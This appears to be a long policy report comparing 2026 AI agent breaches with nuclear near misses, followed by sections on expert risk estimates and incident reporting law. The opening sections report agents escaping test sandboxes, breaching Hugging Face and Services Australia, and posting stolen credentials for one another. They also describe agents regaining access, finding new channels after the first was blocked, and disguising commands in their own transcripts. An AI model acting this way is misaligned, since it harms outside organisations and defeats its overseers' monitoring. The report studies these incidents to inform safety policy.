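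Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, did not notice the incident. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after searching billions of past agent runs. OpenAI waited another 29 days before telling the agency, and said it had spent that time checking the facts. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails that the government gave to parliament, reports that OpenAI wrote to a mailbox meant for tips from the public. Staff opened the message a day and a half later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

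OpenAI apologised. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that staff could now stop a training run if a model used the internet improperly, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

| Organisation breached | First access | Developer recognised the breach | Developer told the organisation | Public announcement |
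|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Three organisations in Anthropic's tests | From April | 24 July | 27 July, but one was still out of reach on 30 July | 30 July |
| Services Australia | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |

### How close the incidents came to mass harm

At Goldsboro, one switch prevented a nuclear explosion. None of the AI incidents came that close to a catastrophe. All five breaches were small accidents in which agents did real but limited harm to outsiders. They were also unplanned tests, since they showed what the models did when a sandbox failed. The Hugging Face intrusion is the strongest candidate for a near miss because the agents defeated several safeguards in a row.

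The table applies the reactor regulators' precursor method to the Hugging Face intrusion. It lists the further steps needed to reach mass harm by one route, an attack on services such as electricity or hospitals.

| Step toward mass harm | Did it happen? | Evidence about how likely it is |
|---|---|---|
| Agents get out of the test environment | Yes | Records of several escapes, but no reliable rate |
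| Agents take control of an outside organisation's systems | Yes | Five organisations breached in 2026 |
| The agents keep their access after defenders respond | Partly | Detection times and one case of regained access |
| Agents reach systems that many lives depend on | No | No example among these incidents |
| Agents disrupt those systems, deliberately or by accident | No | One accidental outage inside OpenAI |
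| Operators can't restore service before many people die | No | Past blackouts and cyberattacks, none of them caused by agents |

Of the four organisations known to have either detected or missed an intrusion, only Hugging Face detected it itself. Such a small sample is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 1% to 81%. The count also excludes intrusions that nobody has found, so the true rate may well be lower than one in four.

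Removing agents can be difficult even after a developer knows about them. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code left over from the earlier attack and used them to regain administrator access to the software service.

Estimates of the later steps depend almost entirely on judgment. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agents were trying to do damage. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on its technical review, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But agents can cause harm without intending to. On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic brought down OpenAI's internal software service, and a similar failure at a hospital could be dangerous.

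Multiplying a guess for every row would give a result no more reliable than the weakest guess. The steps are also not independent. A more capable model would probably be better at escaping, avoiding detection and getting into protected systems, so several probabilities could rise together. The table also covers only one route. An analyst worried about AI-assisted biological weapons would need a different table, and these incidents would hardly appear in it.

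### Comparison with nuclear near misses

NORAD's officers knew about the false alarm of June 1980 immediately, because a warning system is designed to alert them. The AI developers took between nine days and several months to recognise what their agents had done. But when they investigated, they had much better records than historians have of events on the submarine B-59, where the witnesses disagree. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

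Those records may become less trustworthy. The agents spent much effort on ways to alter their own transcripts, and in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had disguised some commands as others. All the falsification they saw was small-scale. The transcripts were also so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

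The public learned of the AI incidents within months, compared with decades for the B-59 incident, but the developers largely decided what to release. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation by Wijk and colleagues and could redact anything that was not already public. The investigators state that they disclosed every redaction important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge considering whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

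METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, including whether a developer's planned fixes would address those causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A reader of the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. That would be better than depending on an invitation. Governments can be secretive too. Australia published the recommendations of its review of the Medicare breach but not the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

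Far more systems run at once in the AI case. Four Soviet submarines carried nuclear torpedoes toward Cuba, whereas OpenAI's July tests launched tens of thousands of agents, and its later review covered billions of runs. At that scale, even very rare behaviour is likely to appear. Agents can also help one another, as when one found 14 sets of Hugging Face credentials and posted them where the others could use them.

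A fix may also not last. AI agents can look for a way around it, whereas the chip that replaced NORAD's faulty one could not. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI closed off the agents' first method of exchanging messages, but by 8 July agents had found another. These later agents ran on the research model, which OpenAI had trained partly while the earlier message board existed. Cutting off a network connection should also protect against the next model, unless that model can find a way around the block. Changing one model's training gives less assurance about a successor with different training.

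### Rising danger or working correction

In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack called it a major warning shot, and possibly the last. The investigator argued that later models may be better at hiding what they do, so developers might not get another incident this visible. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

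Anthropic is more hopeful. It expresses "cautious optimism" because its newest model stopped on its own, and it expects that better monitoring, stricter controls and further alignment work can overcome this kind of risk. Other evidence supports this view. Hugging Face cancelled stolen credentials before OpenAI knew it was involved. The public registry's security systems automatically removed Mythos 5's malicious package. Anthropic also learned from OpenAI's disclosure, which led it to discover three incidents of its own within three days.

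Sagan and Tertrais's dispute over nuclear weapons suggests judging these cases by whether a planned safeguard stopped each one. Safeguards mostly did not stop the attack at Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that it died down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but they do not know why so many ended then. OpenAI's responders intervened a week later. The removal of the malicious package is better evidence of a working safeguard, though the package had already run on 15 systems. The research model's decision to stop is encouraging, but it is one run, and Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from a comparison that was not a controlled experiment.

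The evidence therefore supports the pessimists about containment and, to some extent, the optimists about correction afterwards. It doesn't show how fast the danger is growing, because developers found several of these incidents because they had started looking, and part of any rise in the count comes from that search. Both companies also ran the tests without the safeguards in their commercial products, and they say those safeguards would have detected or blocked this behaviour. That is reassuring about customers' use, but less so about the developers' own laboratories, where the newest models run first.

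### Who must report an AI incident

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Its definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. The voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed, sets reporting deadlines and also covers serious cybersecurity breaches. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to the developers of the largest models.

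| Rules | Where reports go | What developers must report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches under the code | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
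| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Safety incidents, in terms close to California's | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred |

California's definition is narrow. It covers the theft of model weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model) and loss of control of a model, but only if either one injures or kills someone. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if it does so outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack might qualify under the deception provision, since agents tried to falsify their records, but the Medicare breach almost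 certainly would not.

A rule that requires reports only when someone dies will collect few near misses. American reactor operators have to report many events that hurt nobody. If a running reactor shuts down automatically in an emergency, for example, they normally have four hours to notify the regulator.

All the AI deadlines also start when the developer learns of the incident. If they had applied, OpenAI would have missed every one of them by waiting 29 days to tell Services Australia. Only better monitoring could have shortened the roughly 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, because the deadlines would not yet have started.

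Australia still leaves disclosure to the companies. In November 2026 its government accepted all 18 recommendations of the Medicare review, including one to consider mandatory, time-limited reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the government's acceptance creates no duty to report yet and sets no start date. The plan includes a new regulator and some protection from penalties for companies that report promptly, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. This protection is sensible because a company that expects to be punished for what it finds has a reason not to look.

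### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

Reporting helps only if the information reaches people who can use it. In September 1977, eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power, and they realised their mistake in time. Engineers at the company that designed both reactors wanted to warn other plants, but no clear warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island, who made the same mistake.

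American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979 to prevent this from happening again. INPO collects reports of equipment failures and mistakes, works out which ones matter elsewhere and sends the lessons to every plant. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, also inspect and grade each plant about every two years. The utilities' chief executives learn one another's grades, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums. INPO keeps the grades from the public so that staff will speak openly.

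Bhardwaj argues in the October 2026 opinion article *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that AI companies are hostages of one another in the same way, because one company's recklessness puts pressure on the rest. Bhardwaj also argues that they could learn from the nuclear industry's self-regulation. Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure, which is a small example of what regular sharing could achieve. A shared body could have circulated OpenAI's May and June observations before the attack on Hugging Face.

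AI companies, however, have stronger reasons to keep secrets than nuclear utilities did. American utilities in 1979 mostly had local monopolies, so a utility lost little by telling others about a faulty valve. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a full account of an incident may reveal how they train their models. OpenAI limited what the investigators could quote from agents' reasoning for this reason. A lesson about one AI model may also be out of date within months, whereas reactors change slowly enough that a lesson about a valve stays useful for decades.

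INPO also had the backing of a regulator that could shut a plant down, and the two together still missed problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. INPO's teams and the regulator's inspectors had been visiting the plant for years while the hole grew.

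## Experts' probability estimates

Hellman's figure of 1% a year and SaferAI's models of cybercrime both depend partly on estimates that people made by judgment. Researchers have tried to find out which ways of asking people for estimates produce better ones, and whether any of these methods work for catastrophes.

### Kennedy's odds and other informal estimates

President Kennedy gave the most famous estimate of this kind. His adviser Theodore Sorensen wrote in 1965 that Kennedy, looking back, put the odds of the Soviets going to war over Cuba at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Kennedy did not explain how he arrived at the figure, and the war he meant might have stayed conventional. McGeorge Bundy's estimate of 1% was thirty to fifty times lower. Bundy had attended the same meetings, so most of the gap probably came from how they judged what they knew.

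In 1960 the British novelist and physicist C. P. Snow told American scientists that if the arms race continued, some nuclear bombs were certain to go off within ten years. The arms race continued, and no nuclear bomb exploded in war or by accident. If Snow had said the probability was 60%, his forecast could still have been reasonable.

Putting an estimate in words avoids this risk, but readers may misinterpret the words. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the American military chiefs thought the plan had a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", and he reportedly took that to mean the odds were favourable (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*).

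### The Lugar survey

In late 2004 and early 2005, Senator Richard Lugar sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in national security and the spread of weapons, and 85 replied, including former defense secretaries and weapons inspectors. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) gives their median estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world as 10% within five years and 20% within ten. The averages were higher, at 16.4% and 29.2%, because a minority gave very high answers. On the five-year question, six people put the chance at or near zero and nine put it at 50% or more.

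Some of the experts who gave high answers may have meant that they had no idea. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, ran tests that pointed to an unusually large number of answers between 50% and 59%. Psychologists have found that people often say "fifty-fifty" when they don't know. When the answers are averaged, these responses count as high estimates of the risk.

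Lugar warned that his survey was not a scientific poll, but Booker and colleagues found that most documents citing it left the warning out. One paper in a list of citations from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) presents 29.2% as the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States, although Lugar had asked about an attack anywhere in the world.

The attacks did not happen, but the five-year estimates could still have been valid, because an event with a 16% chance usually doesn't happen. A writer at Arms Control Wonk (2009) was therefore mistaken to think, four years after the survey, that 2010 would have to be gruesome for the estimates to be valid. The outcome is a slightly better test of Lugar's combined figure. He suggested that the chance of a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack within ten years might be as high as 70%. If that was right, there was a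 30% chance of seeing none, so the outcome counts only mildly against his figure.

Lugar's questions about new nuclear states are easier to check. Only North Korea, which first tested a weapon in 2006, has become one since the survey. Of the 77 people who predicted how many states would do so within ten years, 69 said two or more. Of the 63 who made a twenty-year prediction, 60 said two or more, and almost three-quarters said between four and ten. Lugar considered the close agreement on the shorter periods notable, but most of the ten-year predictions were wrong.

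### How reactor analysts questioned experts

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission put far more work into its 1990 study of five reactors, NUREG-1150. Its analysts needed probabilities for events inside a melting reactor, which nobody could reproduce at full scale. They redesigned the procedure for consulting experts because reviewers had criticised how a 1987 draft used them.

They first chose the questions that most affected the results and had no accepted answer. For each group of questions, they formed a panel of people from national laboratories, universities, consulting firms and industry to get a range of views. Specialists in decision analysis trained the panels to express beliefs as probabilities. Practice questions with known answers help in such training because they usually show people that their ranges are too narrow.

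The experts then studied the problem and met again to present their analyses to one another. Afterward, an interviewer questioned each expert separately, so nobody had to defend a number in front of colleagues. The interviewers recorded each expert's reasons along with the numbers. Finally, the analysts averaged the answers, giving every expert equal weight.

The analysts also split large questions into smaller ones. Few people could say directly how likely a containment building was to burst. One panel therefore estimated how high the pressure would rise, and another estimated how much pressure the building could withstand, so an expert in steel structures did not need to judge how molten fuel would behave. The analysts then combined the two panels' estimates to calculate how often the pressure would exceed the building's strength.

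Averaging can hide disagreement among experts, as it did for one question about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The panel considered whether molten fuel would spread across the floor and melt through the steel shell of the containment. Some experts thought this nearly certain and others thought it nearly impossible, so the average described almost nobody's view. Later research for the Commission concluded that the shell would very probably survive if water covered the floor and fail if the floor was dry. The record of the disagreement was more useful than the average because researchers could use it to decide what to study.

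### Cooke's weights

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to give better judges more influence. He asks each expert test questions to which he knows the answers and the expert doesn't. For each quantity, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The true value should be below the low one 5% of the time, below the middle one half the time, and above the high one 5% of the time.

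Suppose there are *N* questions, *p* is the expected share of true values in each of the four ranges, and *s* is the share actually found there. Cooke calculates

2N × the sum of s ln(s ÷ p) over the four ranges

and uses a standard statistical table (chi-squared, with three degrees of freedom) to find how often a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. That probability is the calibration score. A second score, for information, is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. The expert's weight is the product of the two.

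In this made-up example, three experts answer ten test questions. The second column shows how many true values fell in each of the four ranges, from lowest to highest.

| Expert | True values in each range | Calibration | Information | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1 | 57% |
| B | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2 | 0.2% |
| C | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0.31 | 2 | 43% |

B gave narrow ranges, but six of the ten true values fell outside them, so B gets almost no weight. If A then puts the chance of an accident at 2%, B at 20% and C at 5%, the plain average is 9% and the weighted average is about 3.3%.

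Discounting B is sensible, since six misses in ten are hard to explain by bad luck. Treating A and C differently is harder to justify, because with so few test questions, luck can determine whose estimates count. Their results differ by one answer, which cuts the calibration score from 0.83 to 0.31.

The test questions must also require the same skill as the real question. Engineers can ask experts about past experiments on pipes before asking them about a particular pipe. For nuclear war, it isn't clear what test questions to ask. Tetlock and colleagues (2023), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Whether specialists did better than generalists depended on the topic. They were better at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes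 to national borders.

### Specialists and superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who led that work, also helped to identify "superforecasters", the people who did best in forecasting tournaments on world events in the 2010s, often without special knowledge of a subject. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which he co-founded, held a tournament on catastrophic risks with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

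The 169 participants first made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams, tried to persuade one another and revised their numbers. The organisers rewarded persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. Superforecasters gave a final median probability of 4% that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the nuclear specialists gave 8%. The medians for human extinction, or a population below 5,000, were 0.074% and 0.55% respectively. Only 13 of the experts specialised in nuclear risk, so another group of specialists could easily have produced different medians.

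Much of the disagreement was about which past rate to start from. Most teams took the past rate of nuclear catastrophe as zero, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki did not kill a tenth of humanity. Others counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons, which gave one or two events in 77 years. One team observed that this choice could change an estimate by a factor of ten or more. Participants also disagreed about nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. This disagreement may explain why the two groups differed more on extinction than on catastrophe.

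In 2024 Williams and colleagues recruited a much larger group of nuclear specialists. Each of the 110 experts had at least five years of relevant work, or two years and a graduate degree. They and 41 superforecasters estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median estimate was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 1% to 18.5%. Hellman's 1% a year would imply about 19% by 2045, so roughly a quarter of the experts gave estimates at least as high as his.

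The table puts the main surveys on an annual basis, assuming a constant risk over the period each one covered.

| Survey | Event | Respondents | Median | Annual equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock and colleagues, 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 11 nuclear experts | 29% | 0.7% |
| Lugar, 2005 | Nuclear attack within ten years | 79 security experts | 20% | 2.2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | Over a tenth of humanity killed by 2100 | 13 nuclear experts | 8% | 0.11% |
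| The same | The same | 88 superforecasters | 4% | 0.05% |
| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | Over ten million killed by 2045 | 110 nuclear experts | 5% | 0.24% |
| The same | The same | 41 superforecasters | 1% | 0.05% |

Much of the variation is reasonable, because a single attack is more likely than a war that kills hundreds of millions. The superforecasters' answers are harder to reconcile. In 2022 they gave a median probability of 1.83% that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, by 2050. In 2024 their median was 1% for more than ten million deaths by 2045. The lower death toll should be much more likely, and a deadline five years earlier can't explain the lower estimate. The group's members and world events had changed, but the answers suggest that even skilled forecasters adjust too little for the size of a disaster.

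It is hard to say whether the specialists or the superforecasters are nearer the truth. Specialists know more, but people who already think a danger is serious are more likely to make a career of studying it. Superforecasters have a record of accuracy, but mostly on questions about the next few months. The forecasts cannot be checked until 2045, so Williams and colleagues also tested how well participants could predict the median expert's answer. The experts who did worst at this gave a median probability of 25% for nuclear catastrophe, against 2% for those who did best. This shows that the most worried experts did not realise how unusual their views were, though they could still be right.

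The choice of experts matters too. Most worked in universities and think tanks, and few came from eastern Europe or East Asia. Those with government ties tended to give lower estimates and those in campaigning organisations higher ones, but the groups were so small that the differences could be due to chance.

### Why skill at ordinary questions may not carry over

Forecasters improve by making many predictions and seeing how they turn out. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), they can't do this for nuclear use because it is so improbable that they would need many nuclear attacks and near misses to learn how well calibrated they were.

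A forecaster could rise to the top of a tournament while greatly overstating every tiny risk, because the usual scoring rule barely penalizes that error. The penalty on each question is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Raising a forecast from 60% to 70% before an event happens cuts the penalty from 0.16 to 0.09. If nuclear weapons aren't used, the penalty is 0.0001 for a forecast of 1% and practically nothing for a forecast of one in a million. Those two forecasts differ by a factor of ten thousand, but the difference between their penalties is only about one seven-hundredth of the drop from 0.16 to 0.09.

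Good Judgment Open asked whether Russia or Belarus would detonate a nuclear device outside their own territory before 1 September 2025. The combined estimate of its 142 forecasters was 1%. No such detonation happened, but this is weak evidence that the estimate was accurate, because the outcome would very probably have been the same if the true chance had been 0.01% or 5%. If about 300 similar questions all had the answer no, that would be good evidence that 1% was too high, but only if the questions were independent, and questions about the same war are not.

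Carnegie researchers asked narrower questions at three workshops in 2024. The 36 participants, who included nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters, considered imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis began with 25 deaths. Participants estimated the chance that it would escalate from each stage to the next, up to a nuclear attack on an American state, and the researchers multiplied these probabilities together.

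For one of the Chinese crises, the highest and lowest estimates of the chance of such an attack differed by a factor of about 10²⁰. If the crisis happened once a second, the highest estimate would mean an attack after eleven seconds on average, and the lowest would mean a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. Participants' area of expertise made no difference to how high their estimates were. Participants were also surprisingly sure how a crisis would escalate, though they said in discussion that it was hard to predict. By their figures, the most likely route accounted for about 70% to 75% of the total chance of an attack, but between them they named five to eight different routes as the most likely in each crisis.

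Some of this spread comes from the method. Several participants struggled with conditional probabilities, and multiplying five small estimates together greatly magnifies the differences between participants. But the Carnegie researchers think most of the uncertainty comes from real disagreement about how wars escalate. If so, better training would make the estimates more consistent but not much more accurate.

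### Estimates of AI catastrophe

Participants in the 2022 tournament answered the same questions about AI, and the gap between specialists' and superforecasters' estimates was wider for AI catastrophe than for nuclear catastrophe. AI Impacts, a research group in California, ran a much larger survey in 2023. It received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, about 15% of those it contacted.

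| Respondents | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2.1% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | The same | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | The same | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because people cannot control AI | 10% |

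The estimates in the last two rows can't both be right, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. AI Impacts put the two questions to different researchers, and the median answer to the narrower question was twice as high. Similarly, the more detailed forecast about a Soviet invasion of Poland got the higher probability in 1982.

The researchers' expectations about work varied even more with the wording. They gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked about occupations instead, they gave a 50% chance that all of them would be fully automatable by 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

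The format of the answer also affects people's estimates. In one experiment, the Forecasting Research Institute asked some members of the public for the chance of extinction from AI as a percentage. Others saw examples of very unlikely events and then chose odds of "1 in" some number. The median was a few percent in the first group and less than one in a million in the second. Most people have little practice with small probabilities, and 1% can look like the smallest answer available. Professional forecasters should be less prone to this, but their own answers about ten million and 800 million deaths suggest that it affects them too.

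More discussion may not narrow the disagreement much. In another of the institute's projects, eleven people who were very worried about AI and eleven sceptics spent eight weeks examining one another's arguments. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 20%, and the sceptics' was about 0.1%. Both were close to where they had started. Both groups expected powerful AI eventually, but they disagreed more about how quickly it would arrive and how hard it would be to control.

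The institute has since set up a panel of AI experts that it surveys repeatedly. In the first results, published in late 2025, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that progress had been closest to a "rapid" scenario. In that scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer. Such a panel can learn from its mistakes within a few years, at least in forecasting what AI can do.

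### Forecasts of AI progress that were too low

Some forecasts about AI can already be checked. In 2021, forecasters recruited by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt expected the best AI system to solve about 13% of a set of difficult school mathematics problems by June 2022. The best system solved 50%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. For the AI progress outcomes that occurred, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% and specialists 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*.

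The specialists did better, but both groups underestimated how fast progress would be. These results cover only a few questions, and progress on all of them depended on the same general improvement in language models. Forecasters have also erred in the other direction, as when Steinhardt's forecasters overestimated how quickly image-recognition systems would become resistant to deliberate tampering.

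Specialists' higher estimates of catastrophe are not necessarily nearer the truth, even if they predict AI progress better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI will reach some dangerous ability by 2030, and a 4% chance of catastrophe if it does. Another gives 90% and 40%. Their overall estimates of catastrophe are 0.4% and 36%. If AI reaches the ability, those estimates should become 4% and 40%. The first forecaster was badly wrong about progress and has to raise the estimate tenfold, but the remaining gap comes from the two forecasters' different beliefs about what would happen next, which nobody has tested.

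In a study the institute published in July 2025, specialists in biology and biosecurity put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. They thought this would rise to 1.5% if AI could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but a later comparison suggested that a model released in April 2025 already had. By their own reasoning, the experts should now expect an annual risk of about 1.5%. The test result is not evidence for the fivefold increase itself, which depends on how often people would try to cause an epidemic and what else would stop them.

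The early nuclear age had a similar split. In the Franck Report of June 1945, Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago warned that other countries might need only three or four years to catch up. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later. A CIA memorandum written three weeks after that test still gave 1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. The Chicago scientists also feared a surprise nuclear attack on every major American city, which has not happened. Their accuracy about the technology was a reason to take that fear seriously, but it couldn't show how Soviet leaders would behave.

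### Whether governments should use the numbers

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that governments should not base policy on such estimates. In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that analysts cannot estimate the risk of extinction by AI from past cases, because nothing similar has happened, and cannot calculate it from theory. They say this leaves only personal judgment, and that a forecaster's good record on ordinary questions does not show skill at judging very rare events.

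Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that a forecaster's intuition is not such a reason. They favour measures that would be worthwhile across a wide range of views about the risk, and they do not conclude that AI is safe.

Defenders of numerical estimates usually reply that a government can't avoid judging the risk by refusing to state a number. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, had been sceptical of forecasts of nuclear use but changed his mind during the war in Ukraine, as he explained in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and (Sort Of) Love Nuclear Forecasting* (2023). American officials were already limiting their support for Ukraine out of concern about escalation, so they must have been making some assumption about how likely it was. Supplying weapons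 for an attempt to retake Crimea could be reasonable if the attempt had a 0.01% chance of provoking a Russian nuclear attack, but would be much harder to justify if the chance were 10%. Acton thought officials would do better to state their assumptions and argue about them. Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Webinar Recap* reports that speakers at a forecasting event also argued that forecasting only makes implicit predictions explicit.

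The reply is correct, but a decision implies only that the probability is above or below some threshold, and often that is all an official needs to judge. Suppose a government turns down a precaution that costs $1 billion a year and would halve the risk of a disaster that would do $10 trillion of damage. If it is weighing only expected costs and benefits, it must think the annual probability is below 0.02%. It doesn't have to know whether the figure is 0.01% or one in a billion.

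The Cuban missile crisis shows the danger of leaving assumptions unstated. Acton describes how advisers who wanted to bomb the Soviet missiles treated the chance of escalation as if it were zero. Those who opposed bombing treated the harm from a nuclear war as if it were infinite, which made its probability irrelevant. If the advisers had given numerical estimates, each side would have had to defend an assumption it took for granted, although Kennedy could not have determined from the estimates alone who was right.

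The journalist Bob Woodward reported that in the autumn of 2022, American officials had an intelligence assessment that if Ukrainian forces surrounded Russian troops in Kherson, there was a 50% chance that Russia's president would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons. The Russians withdrew before they were surrounded, so nobody will know how good the estimate was. The fear of escalation apparently led the United States to mount a diplomatic campaign warning Russia against nuclear use. These warnings would have been sensible even if the chance had been 5%, because they had little downside. The same fear also contributed to American reluctance to send Ukraine long-range weapons. That reluctance did Ukraine serious harm, and whether it was justified depended heavily on a probability that nobody could check.

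This record supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument when a precaution is expensive and its value depends on a disputed estimate. Their argument is weaker for inexpensive precautions, which a rough estimate can justify, and for technical questions like those in NUREG-1150, where experts can draw on experiments. The nuclear surveys also suggest that experts and superforecasters agree more about how much precautions would reduce the risk than about how large the risk is. The median expert's estimate of nuclear catastrophe was five times the median superforecaster's. But when Williams and colleagues asked about the combined effect of six measures, including a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis, the experts thought they would cut the risk by 50% and the superforecasters by 42%.

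The National Academies likewise conclude that officials may find comparisons between options more useful than an estimate of the absolute risk. But a comparison can't show whether a measure is worth its cost, since halving a risk of one in a billion is worth very little. Scouras, in *Framing the Questions*, doubts that analysts will ever determine the risk of nuclear war precisely, but thinks the attempt could still help policy.

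Carnegie's researchers recommend that intelligence agencies give leaders the full range of individual estimates behind any agreed figure, and that leaders ask advisers which route to nuclear war they have in mind. Two advisers who both say 5% may be worried about different dangers, and a measure that addresses one could do nothing about the other. The same advice would suit a panel on AI. An expert who fears that AI will help someone make a biological weapon and one who fears losing control of AI agents could both say 5%, and a minister who saw only the median would not know which danger to plan for.

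## Historical comparison between nuclear technology and AI

Many people argue about AI directly from nuclear history, without estimating probabilities. For example, only nine states have nuclear weapons, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that other countries do not divert nuclear material to make them. Some therefore want a similar agency for AI. The nuclear record supports this proposal only if the reasons that inspections worked also apply to AI.

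### What 43 studies took from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for works in English, and checked their reference lists for more. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear case. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without studying a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing agreements to particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons.

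| Problem in AI governance | Nuclear cases studied | Example of a lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Early control of a new technology | Secrecy among physicists, the Manhattan Project, the Baruch Plan | Rivals will reject a plan that locks in one country's lead |
| Rivalry between states | The arms race, deterrence, Atoms for Peace | States might deter one another by threatening AI data centres |
| International agreements | The IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, arms control treaties | Inspectors may find chips easier to check than software |
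| Safety rules within a country | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, liability law | Developers should have to show that risks are below a set limit |

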